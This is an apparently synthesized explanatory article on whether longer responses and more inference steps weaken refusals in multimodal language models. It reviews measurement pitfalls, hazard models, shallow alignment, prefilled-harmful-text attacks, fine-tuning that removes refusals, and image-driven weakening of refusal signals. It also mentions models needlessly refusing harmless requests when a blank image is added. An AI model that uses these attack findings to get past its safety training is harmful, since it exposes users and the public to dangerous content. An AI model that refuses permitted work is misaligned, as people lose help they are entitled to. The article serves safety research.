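# How longer generation and more inference steps affect safety in multimodal language models

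## What counts as a longer response and how to test whether length weakens safety

A multimodal language model takes images, and sometimes audio or video, along with text. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests. Several research groups have reported that the models decline less reliably when they write longer responses or take more inference steps. If that is right, a model that passes a safety test with short answers could fail in use, where answers and chains of reasoning often run to thousands of words. But the evidence is hard to interpret, because much of it comes from text-only models and many comparisons change the request, the model or the scoring at the same time as the length.

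### From an image and a prompt to a response

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. An image must be converted into a similar form before the model can use it. In the common design described in *Vision Inference Former* (2026), a vision encoder (a neural network that processes images) turns the image into a sequence of vectors called visual tokens. A small connector maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words, and the model then receives visual and text tokens as one sequence. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), points out that multimodal models inherit the weaknesses of their underlying language model and gain new ones from image input.

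A single image can take up hundreds of input tokens or more. Google's Gemma 3 models process images at 896 by 896 pixels, which the encoder divides into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* counts an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels as 1,024 patches, then applies a multiplier of 1.2 to get 1,229 input tokens.

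The model writes its response one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and everything it has written so far. The software picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an end-of-response marker or reaches the operator's token limit. Generation depth is the number of tokens the model has written since the end of the user's request. A large image makes the prompt longer but does not increase generation depth.

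Lowering the token limit cuts off the later part of a response but doesn't change the earlier part. A model stopped by a limit of 200 tokens has the same probabilities for those tokens as it would have had with a limit of 2,000.

### What refusal training does

A refusal is a response that declines a harmful request and gives no harmful content. In traditional refusal training, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes it for OpenAI's models, the model learns to judge the user's intent from the prompt and then either comply fully or decline outright. This training tends to produce short, similar refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested two text-only models on 1,000 harmful instructions, and half of the responses from one of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, opened with "I cannot provide information".

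In 2025, OpenAI changed the method for GPT-5 to what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion training. The reward for a response is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A clearly unsafe response gets no reward however helpful it is, while a response that gives general information and leaves out the dangerous detail can get a high one. A safe response can now run to several paragraphs, so shortness and safety are less closely linked than before. The graders score only the final response, so the reasoning that a model writes beforehand affects the reward only by changing that response.

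### How researchers measure attack success

The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate: the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, as decided by a judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the purpose or a general chat model with grading instructions. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used set of 510 harmful behaviours of which 110 involve an image, give the definition as

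ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

where x_i is one of N test requests for the behaviour y, f_T(x_i) is the model's response with T tokens generated, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The number of tokens T is part of the definition. An attack success rate at 100 tokens and one at 2,000 tokens are measurements of two different quantities, even for the same model and the same requests.

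Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, count the maximum number of tokens among the settings of the system under test, along with the system prompt and the sampling temperature. In their medical example, nobody would accept that a new treatment is better just because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Many published comparisons of "short" and "long" conditions have the same defect, because the long condition gives harm more time to appear.

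### Four things called "longer"

The simplest case is a longer answer. The model writes more text for the user, and each added sentence could contain harmful detail.

A response can also be longer because its reasoning trace is longer. The trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer, and a multimodal reasoning model is a multimodal language model trained to write one. Operators often hide the trace from the user, so harmful material in it may never reach anyone. Some judges score only the answer, so that material may also go uncounted. A trace also gives the model room to identify a request as harmful, so there are reasons to expect longer traces to improve safety as well as to weaken it.

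Diffusion language models fill in a masked response over repeated passes, called denoising steps, instead of writing it from left to right. The operator can set the response length and the number of steps separately, so a model can take four times as many steps without generating more tokens.

More turns or tool calls lengthen a conversation by adding text from outside the model, such as user messages, web pages or program output. This adds new information as well as tokens, so a model that complies at the fifth turn may be responding to something that first appeared in the fourth.

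The phrase "inference steps" can refer to any of the last three, and in some designs to none of them. Looped language models, for instance, pass each token through the same layers several times, which adds computation but no text. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested two small text-only models of this type and found that more loops lowered attack success on plain harmful requests but could raise it when the requests took the form of an attack.

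### Where the claim comes from

*MIDAS* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), makes the claim about multimodal models in its abstract. It states that previous studies introduced additional inference steps, which "disrupt security attention" and, as a result, made models easier to mislead into producing malicious content. The abstract summarises this earlier work in a single sentence and does not define security attention.

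The attack in the paper changes how the model receives the harmful request as well as how many steps the model takes, and so do the attacks in the family of studies the abstract refers to. When success rises in such a study, the cause may be the added steps, the altered request, or both. A request that is harder to recognise as harmful would probably succeed more often at any length. These studies show that certain attacks work, and their results are consistent with an effect of length but do not isolate it.

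### Exposure and decay

Total risk can rise with length in two ways, which call for different remedies. Even a study that varied only length would leave open which one caused the rise.

Divide a response into n stretches of equal length. Let h be the chance that the model begins to give harmful content in a stretch, provided that it has not done so before. Statisticians call such a conditional chance a hazard. If h is the same in every stretch, the chance of getting to the end without harm is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times, and the total risk is

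P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

If h is 1% per 100 tokens, a 200-token response has two stretches and a total risk of about 2%, while a 2,000-token response has twenty stretches and a total risk of about 18%. The model is as safe in the last 100 tokens as in the first 100. Exposure is this rise in total risk from writing more text when the risk per stretch stays the same.

Decay means that the hazard, the risk per stretch of text, rises as the output gets longer. If the hazard differs between stretches, the formula becomes P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). The table compares a constant hazard with one that climbs slowly and one that disappears after the opening.

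| Hazard per 100 tokens | Total risk at 200 tokens | At 1,000 tokens | At 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout (exposure only) | 2.0% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 1% at first, 0.1 points higher in each later stretch (decay) | 2.1% | 13.6% | 32.6% |
| 1% for the first 200 tokens, then zero | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

At 200 tokens, the three models in the table are nearly indistinguishable. At 2,000 tokens, the first two are both much riskier, so a rising attack success rate indicates decay only if it rises above the exposure curve. Under pure exposure, ten separate answers of 200 tokens carry the same total risk as one answer of 2,000 tokens, so splitting a long job into short ones does not reduce the risk. Under decay, the single long answer is riskier than the ten short ones combined.

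Research on whether AI agents finish their tasks uses the same mathematics. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard per minute of human working time fitted agents' success rates on a suite of mostly software tasks about as well as a more complicated curve did. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord recommends the constant hazard as a baseline, since departures from it would show whether agents get worse or better as a task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes of decline and found that the constant-hazard shape fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. These studies didn't directly measure harmful answers, but they show that success can fall steeply with length while the rate of failure per step stays constant.

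Pooling data from different requests can make the hazard appear to fall even when it is constant for each request. Suppose that half the requests in a test set have a constant hazard of 5% per 100 tokens and the other half a constant hazard of 0.1%. The combined hazard starts at about 2.6% but drops to 1.4% after 2,000 tokens, because most of the risky requests have already produced harm and left the pool. An analyst who looked only at the combined curve would conclude that the model gets safer as it writes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves other analysts had read as evidence of a falling hazard in agent tasks are equally compatible with hazards that are constant, or even rising, within each task.

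Pooling requests that each have a constant hazard can make the pooled hazard fall but not rise, as long as responses that end safely stay in the count. A rising pooled curve is therefore fairly good evidence of decay, while a flat or falling one is poor evidence against it. Running each task several times gives more information, because it shows how much the tasks differ. Zhao applied this idea to public agent data. In one release, the results for five frontier models suggested that the hazard does not stay level or fall, under assumptions that could not be tested with the data. In a second release, the answer depended on how the human working times had been obtained. Zhao concludes that settling the question requires experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

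Research on factual accuracy has run into a similar difficulty. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reviews earlier work by four groups. Two found more errors in later text, and a third found that precision declined over longer outputs. The fourth found that longer descriptions did not contain more hallucinations (invented content).

### What else changes when the response gets longer

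A response's length depends partly on whether the model refuses or complies. A refusal usually ends after a sentence or two, while a compliant response goes on to provide what the user wanted, so harmful responses will tend to be longer even if length has no effect on safety. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reports that text-only models reasoned longer for harmful answers than for safe ones, and SafeChain (discussed in "Refusal during a long reasoning trace") also found that unsafe responses were longer. Both findings are correlations between two outcomes, so they don't show that length weakens safety.

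Early refusals can also make safety appear to weaken as responses get longer. Suppose 80 of 100 responses are refusals that end within the first 100 tokens, and one other response turns harmful in that stretch, a rate of 1%. If one of the 19 remaining responses turns harmful in the next stretch, the rate rises to about 5%. This increase occurs because the refusals are no longer counted, even though the model has not become less safe.

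A low token limit can also distort the measurement. It can make a model look safer than it is by cutting off a response before the harmful part, or less safe by cutting off a late refusal. Late refusals occur in multimodal models. *The Safety Reminder* (2025) tracked where refusal phrases appeared in the responses of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B to harmful requests with images, and concluded that the models' recognition of harm grew as the output got longer.

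Researchers have known since early 2024 that attack success rates depend on the token limit. At that time, many papers scored responses by searching for stock refusal phrases, and token limits differed between papers. Mazeika and colleagues showed that the choice of limit could change the measured success rate by up to 30%, which made comparisons between papers nearly meaningless. For HarmBench, they fixed the limit at 512 tokens and trained a classifier to replace the phrase search. They also tested candidate classifiers on difficult cases, such as responses that begin with a refusal and then comply, and found that several commonly used ones failed. The 512-token limit is still in use, although newer models have replaced those it was chosen for. It suits a chat answer of a few paragraphs, but a reasoning model can use several times as many tokens before its answer begins.

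Phrase searches have also become less reliable because the wording of refusals has changed. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models released by OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4%, so a search for "I'm sorry" would miss nearly all refusals from the newer models. The choice of judge can also change a result substantially. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), asking the same unchanged requests many times gave an apparent success rate of 100% by phrase search and 50% when a language model graded the answers.

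Judges that read the whole response also make mistakes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 text responses. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. The other three judges, general chat models with grading instructions, caught between 6% and 65%. Adding one refusal sentence to the start of a harmful response reversed 39% to 88% of the chat models' correct verdicts and 0.4% of the classifier's. Long responses have more room to mix refusal and compliance in this way. Gao tested only refusals at the beginning, so it is unclear how the same judges treat a response that complies first and refuses later. Gao also cut every response to its first 512 tokens before scoring.

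A judge model may react to length itself. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, the judges chose the longer of two responses in 68.7% of the cases where people had called a tie and the judge had not. A judge that prefers longer answers when comparing quality does not necessarily rate them as more harmful. But a detector that can raise an alarm at any point in a response has more chances to raise a false one when a safe response is longer. *TRACE* (2026) describes such a detector and compares it with another. On one of the test sets, most of the false alarms from both detectors fell on the longest fifth of the safe responses. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per 100 tokens, false alarms alone would produce the whole exposure curve from 2% to 18%, even for a perfectly safe model.

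Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues ran the most direct check on whether judges penalise or reward length, using text-only models. They took 998 responses that a language model had classified as refusals, each 6 to 95 words long, and correlated word count with a harmfulness score from 1 (safest) to 5. Longer refusals scored as slightly more harmful (r = 0.208). Length accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores, which was small to begin with because 96.3% of the refusals had the safest score. The refusals came from three versions of one model. The version with the longest refusals on average used 71 words and the version with the shortest used 17, but both had a mean score of 1.09.

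The researchers did not set the length of these refusals, so the correlation cannot show whether the judge gave longer refusals worse scores because of the extra words or because they contained slightly more objectionable content. In a second test, the researchers paired each request with a terse refusal and with a padded one that added words but no content. The judge gave both the safest score, so padding alone did not change this judge's scores. The test covered only refusals of under a hundred words, from outputs capped at 100 tokens, so it does not show how a judge would score a response of several thousand.

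### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive test would keep the model, image, request wording and sampling settings the same and change only how much the model writes. Length is easy to set in diffusion language models because the operator chooses it in advance. *TrustLDM* (2026) varied it directly, and the section "Generation length and denoising steps in diffusion language models" reports the results. Length is harder to set in a model that writes from left to right, but the experimenter can set a budget for the reasoning trace or add one sentence naming a target length to every prompt.

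Asking for a longer answer may also amount to asking for more detail, which could change the model's behaviour from the first word. To check for this, the design compares how often harm appears in the first 200 tokens of the long and short responses. The rates should be the same. If the rate is higher in the long responses, the instruction is having an effect of its own, and the experimenter has to allow for it before attributing anything to depth.

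Judges should score responses in passages of equal size, shown in shuffled order, so that neither the length of the whole response nor the position of the passage affects the score. People would also label a sample from every depth, because a change in the judges' accuracy with depth could be mistaken for a decline in safety. Responses cut off by the token limit need their own category. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) does this for reasoning tests by classifying each response at every token budget as completed correctly, completed incorrectly or unfinished. A safety test would record whether the response has produced harmful content, has ended without any, or is still running without any. Comparisons would use many runs of the same request at each length, so that differences between requests could not be mistaken for an effect of length.

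*The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a good model for separating the effect of an image from the effect of length. The researchers sent multimodal models the same harmless but sensitive-sounding requests with and without a blank picture. Adding the picture raised refusals by 23 to 51 percentage points on three of four commercial models. To test whether the extra input tokens were the cause, the researchers padded the text for an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with neutral filler until it matched the image's token count. At the largest size, about 2,300 tokens, the model refused 86% of the requests with the picture and 54% with the filler, the same rate as for plain text. This experiment tested input length and needless refusals, so it leaves open the effect of generation depth. However, a study that compares short text-only exchanges with long exchanges about images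 also varies the presence of an image, which can change refusal rates by tens of points. A study of length therefore needs an image in every condition or in none, with a separate comparison to show whether the image alters the effect of length.

The test would need many runs. With a hazard of 1% per 100 tokens, 1,000 runs yield about 20 harmful responses by token 200. Given the statistical uncertainty in that count, the exposure formula predicts a total risk between 11% and 25% at 2,000 tokens, which is below the 33% in the decay example. Running each request once in a set of 100, a common size for a safety benchmark, would yield about two harmful responses by token 200, which is too few for a useful prediction.

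## Why refusal depends on the first tokens

The best-known explanation for a link between length and safety is that safety training may mainly change the first few tokens a model writes and leave its later behaviour much as it was. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, named this pattern shallow alignment and gave the first systematic evidence for it, although they credit other groups with noticing similar patterns earlier. All their models were text-only.

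### Comparing models before and after safety training

Qi and colleagues compared base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training, with the chat models that developers built from them. They used one pair from Meta's Llama 2 family and one from Google's Gemma family, with about 7 billion parameters per model. For each of 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, they used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer. They then gave both models in a pair the same request and answer, and compared the two models' probabilities for the next token at every position.

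Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · ln(P(v) / Q(v))

Here P(v) is the chat model's probability for token v, Q(v) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when both models give every token the same probability. Suppose there were only two tokens, one of which starts a refusal. If the chat model gave that token 95% and the base model gave it 5%, the divergence would be about 2.65. If they gave it 50% and 45%, the divergence would be about 0.005.

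In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. The chat models differed from their base models much more in how they would begin an answer to a harmful request than in how they would continue a harmful answer.

Later comparisons found the same pattern. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) places the largest differences in roughly the first 10 tokens. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at later ones for Llama 3.1 8B, a newer text-only model. They also listed the tokens that the base model still favoured more than the aligned model did. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, so the divergence reflects changes in style as well as safety.

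### Why a few words can be enough

The chat models began nearly all their refusals with the same few phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

Those openings greatly reduced harmful answers even in models without safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its response with one of five refusal phrases, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, and a base model has already learned this pattern. Safety training can therefore succeed just by making the opening words of a refusal more likely.

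The probability of a particular harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can therefore prevent the answer just by reducing the first token's probability to zero, even if the model would be certain to complete the answer after producing that token.

Ordinary training rarely teaches a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example responses do not normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning that graders could penalise.

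Qi and colleagues then tested what happened when the response did not begin with a refusal. They supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. They repeated the test after briefly fine-tuning the model on 256 examples that paired a harmful request with a refusal. In half of these examples, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model had to learn to switch to refusing partway through. Harmless requests in the training data helped preserve its normal behaviour.

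| Harmful tokens already in the response | Attack success before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

With no supplied tokens, the original model's rate was near zero. The further training also raised the divergence from the base model at later positions, as the researchers intended. General quality fell slightly, with a judge preferring the model's answers to those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The tests stopped at 40 tokens, well within the range that the training covered.

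Because sampling is random, unusual sampling settings or enough repeated attempts can produce an opening other than a refusal, even when no one writes part of the response. Attacks that varied the sampling settings had a success rate of 54.9% on the original model and 11.3% on the retrained one.

In another experiment, protecting the opening of the response during training was enough to preserve most refusals. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. With an added penalty that kept the first five tokens close to the original model's and only weakly constrained the rest, the rate reached 4.6%.

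### Autoregressive consistency

Qi and colleagues described shallow alignment and suggested reasons for it, but did not derive it from the way models learn. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a derivation based on autoregressive consistency, their name for a model's tendency to continue in whatever direction the text has already taken. Formally, a base model has this property on a set of responses if, for any small number ε, there is a position after which it always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. The definition sets no limit on how late that position can come, but it has to come within the first few tokens to explain shallow alignment.

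The argument is that a model learns little from tokens it already predicts with high probability. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example responses, training raises the score of the correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. The increase is therefore 95 times as large for a token at 5% as for one at 99%. A base model gives "I cannot" a low probability as a reply to a harmful request, but after those words it gives the rest of the refusal a fairly high probability, so most of the learning takes place at the opening.

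Lyu and colleagues prove that the training signal at late positions is at most a constant times √(2ε). They extend the result to many training steps, if the steps are small enough, and to direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Under these assumptions, the late positions stay close to the base model throughout training.

The theorem assumes that the model is nearly certain of the next token, but the measured probabilities were much lower. On 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the next token a higher probability once the response was under way, and the average levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues call this a soft version of the property and point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do. However, with ε at 0.5 the factor √(2ε) equals 1, so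 the theorem no longer guarantees any reduction in the signal. The average probably mixes tokens that the model found nearly certain with others that it did not expect, and the argument applies only to the nearly certain ones. The argument makes a weaker signal at late positions plausible, but it does not show that the signal vanishes.

If models tend to continue whatever text is already there, a harmful passage anywhere in a response should lead to more harmful text. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short harmful passage partway through a refusal and letting the model continue. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each given different further training.

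| Further training | Passage at the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Partway through a refusal, 25 tokens | Partway through, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusals after a harmful passage at any point | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

With ordinary refusal training, the position of the passage made almost no difference. Training on harmful openings, the remedy that Qi and colleagues had proposed, protected the start much better than the middle. It also weakened as the harmful text got longer: this version had practised on openings of 50 tokens, and attack success more than doubled between 50 and 100. Training on passages at any point gave the best protection in the middle, and the same was true for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it. (Methods that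 re-trigger a refusal at any depth belong to "Interventions that act while the model is writing".)

These results contradict an assumption in some earlier theory. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that once a response starts refusing, it keeps refusing, which can be false when someone else writes part of the response. But the experiments don't show how often a model abandons a refusal on its own, because the researchers supplied the harmful passage every time. The scoring was also crude, because an attack counted as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. A model that refused later or in different words was therefore scored as unsafe.

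### A different explanation, and models that are less shallow

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, which covers training that scores the harm of the whole response and penalises departures from the base model. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the full response, given its first t tokens. Young proves that the training signal at position t equals the covariance between hₜ and a term for how the model's parameters affect the choice of that token. If the earlier tokens already determine whether the response will be harmful, hₜ is the same whichever token comes next. The covariance is then zero, so there is no training signal to change the model's behaviour at that position. Young calls the last position that still affects the outcome the harm horizon.

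The two explanations differ on what would make alignment deeper because Lyu and colleagues attribute the fading signal to later tokens being predictable, while Young attributes it to those tokens no longer affecting how harmful the response is. Young's account implies that training should reach further into a response when its safety depends on something that comes late. OpenAI's safe-completion training may be such a case, because the dangerous detail it teaches a model to leave out could come several paragraphs into a response. Testing this would require the model's probabilities before and after safety training, which developers of closed models do not release.

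Two recent methods show a different pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before making a decision. The divergence between the trained and untrained models was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, which is evidence that the decision controlled what followed. With *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for reasoning models, the divergence stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety data, and stayed low on general data. Shallow alignment therefore results from particular training methods, and a finding from Llama 2 may not hold for a model that learned to reason about safety.

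High divergence at late positions does not prove safety either. All positions share the same parameters, so changes aimed at the opening can alter later tokens in ways unrelated to harm. Young recommends also measuring how likely the model is to turn back from harmful text at each depth.

### What an image adds

Refusal in multimodal models probably depends on the first words of the response too. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) reports that these models typically refuse with standard phrases learned in safety training. Part of the mechanism also seems to carry over from text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) extracted refusal-related activation patterns from the underlying language model and found that they could also steer responses to images and video. The method acts at the first generated token and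 corrects for the mismatch between images and text, which otherwise pushed the model to refuse harmless images.

An image can weaken the refusal signal, the internal pattern that predicts refusal, before the model has written anything. In *HiddenDetect* (ACL 2025), Jiang, Gao and colleagues examined LLaVA-1.6-7B, CogVLM-chat-v1.1 and Qwen-VL-Chat. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and the last layer's output determines the probabilities for the next token. The researchers converted the activations after every layer, at the final position of the prompt, into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then calculated how closely those scores matched 20 tokens associated with refusal, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately".

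Direct harmful requests produced a strong refusal signal across the layers. Jailbreak requests, which express the same intention indirectly, produced a weaker signal that peaked in later layers, and adding a generated image moved the peak even later. Later peaks were associated with higher attack success rates.

"Later" here means in a deeper layer of the network. All of these measurements come from a single position, the end of the prompt, so a signal that peaks in layer 28 instead of layer 20 still arises before the first token of the response. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how the signal changed during generation, so their result is separate from delayed safety awareness, in which a model detects the harm only after it has begun to comply.

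The weakening depended on the indirect wording as well as the image, because direct requests with a matching image still produced a strong signal. There is some evidence that these layers affect behaviour. Scaling up the weights of layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA by 20% made the model reject 49 harmless but alarming-sounding requests instead of 33.

*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) found that in Qwen2-VL, the visual tokens in successful image attacks stayed further from the model's representation of unsafe concepts than those in failed attacks. The gap was small in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones.

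Together with shallow alignment, these findings suggest how an image could lead to a long harmful response. The image and the wording weaken the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, the model opens with something other than a refusal, and little in its training makes it start refusing later. This explanation is an inference, since the evidence for the last step comes from text-only models. If it is correct, the image has its effect at the first token, before the length of the response can matter.

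### Does shallow alignment predict rising risk?

Shallow alignment explains why a harmful response tends to continue once it has begun. Decay, however, concerns responses that have been safe so far. For a plain harmful request, shallow alignment suggests that the hazard of these responses should fall as they get longer, because the opening largely settles the outcome and a refusal also tends to continue. The model in the previous section whose hazard disappeared after the first 200 tokens showed a similar pattern.

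In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, the researchers increased the amount of harmful text in the response, not just its length, so the rise from 42.1% to 57.0% is not clear evidence of decay with length. Most of the effect was present at 5 tokens, and going from 20 to 40 added less than one point. The comparison by Lyu and colleagues is closer to a test of position because they placed the same harmful passage either at the start or after part of a refusal. After ordinary refusal training, the results for the two placements differed by zero to two points. However, they averaged over random positions and did not report how the result changed with depth.

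Measured attack success can also rise with generation length even when the first token decided the outcome, because a low token limit may cut off a compliant response before its harmful part. Detectors do not easily rule this out. *TRACE* estimates a hazard for every token, but it was trained only on labels for whole responses, so the token that triggers its alarm may not be where the harm began.

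Shallow alignment could produce decay when a response opens with neither a refusal nor anything harmful. For example, a request might call for a long, mostly harmless answer in which a later passage could include a dangerous detail. If safety training affected only the opening, the model would be no more careful at that passage than its base model. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% in the first 100 tokens, where training has an effect, and 1% per 100 tokens after that, as in the base model. A test at 100 tokens would measure a risk of 0.1%, and the exposure formula would then give about 2% at 2,000 tokens, but the actual risk would be 17.5%. The risk per 100 tokens would rise once and then stay level.

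Whether this happens depends on how the base model behaves at those later positions, which the KL comparison does not measure. As Young points out, the comparison shows where training changed the model, and a base model may already be safe, or harmful, at positions that training did not change. A base model that has written 1,000 tokens of harmless explanation may be likely to write more of it. To find out, researchers would have to let both models continue harmless answers of different lengths and count how often each model's continuation turns harmful.

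## What happens to attention on the image and the instructions

Even if safety training changed every position in a response equally, a model could behave differently late in a long answer because its use of the image and the instructions changes as it writes. Attention is the mechanism through which a language model uses earlier tokens to compute the next one. In the multimodal models tested so far, attention on the image usually falls soon after the response begins. Work on text-only models has found that instructions can lose influence too. The *MIDAS* abstract doesn't define "security attention", but the term may refer to a similar effect.

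### Why each earlier token's share falls

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. When the model processes position i, a head gives each token j in the sequence so far a score s_ij and converts the scores into weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

The sum runs over all the tokens so far, so the weights add up to one. The head then takes a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. Every new token adds a term to the sum, so the weight on each older token goes down unless its score rises to compensate.

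Suppose a prompt has 256 image tokens and 44 text tokens. The table shows how attention would divide if every token had the same score, and how the image's share would change if each image token had five times the weight of any other token.

| Tokens written | Image share, equal scores | Prompt text share, equal scores | Image share, five times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 15% | 97% |
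| 300 | 43% | 7% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 2% | 39% |

The image's share of attention stays constant only if the weight of each image token, relative to the other tokens, grows in proportion to the amount of text. The share should therefore be expected to fall as text is added, even in a model that has no difficulty using the image. Findings that the added text alone can't explain are more informative, as are results from experiments that remove the image and measure what changes.

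### Measurements on images

*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) measured attention in eight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. The models answered questions from four image benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, general perception and visual illusions. In every model, attention on the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then fell, while attention on the model's own output kept rising. Attention on the image also fell when the researchers took only the highest value across all layers and heads for each token.

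They then deleted every image token partway through the response, so later tokens could no longer attend to the image. The table gives accuracy for some Qwen3-VL models.

| Benchmark and model size | Image kept | Deleted at token 50 | At 100 | At 200 | At 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath (mathematics), 8B | 72.3% | 64.6% | 69.9% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| LogicVista (logic), 8B | 50.9% | 34.4% | 42.9% | 49.1% | 50.7% |
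| LogicVista, 32B | 51.6% | 27.9% | 35.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |
| HallusionBench (illusions), 4B | 74.6% | 72.7% | 74.7% | 74.2% | 74.6% |

Deleting the image at token 200 lowered the score by less than two points in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. In the remaining one, the 32B model lost more than five points on LogicVista. On two video benchmarks, deleting the video at token 50 often made little difference, although the 32B model lost more than five points on one of them.

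These averages include responses that ended before the deletion. The prompts asked for a brief account of the model's thinking, and the 4B model's answers on HallusionBench averaged only 109 tokens, so a deletion at token 200 came too late to affect many of them. The results therefore describe answers of a few hundred tokens better than long reasoning traces. Also, after the image is deleted, later tokens can still attend to the stored representations of the question and earlier output, which can carry visual information.

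In *v1*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave TVC-7B, a multimodal reasoning model, images with a marked region and asked for a caption that would identify that region. Total attention on the image fell steadily as the model wrote. In the middle and late layers examined, tokens inside the region initially received more attention than the average for the whole image, but by the middle of the caption they received only about 0.8 times that average. Adding text reduces the share of all image tokens alike and leaves this ratio unchanged, so the model's attention must also have shifted within the image, away from the marked region.

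### Longer reasoning and errors about the image

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight multimodal reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five perception benchmarks. In the attention analysis, the reasoning model put less weight on the image and more on the instructions. The models differ in training as well as generation length, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of length (see "Multimodal reasoning models compared with the models they were built from").

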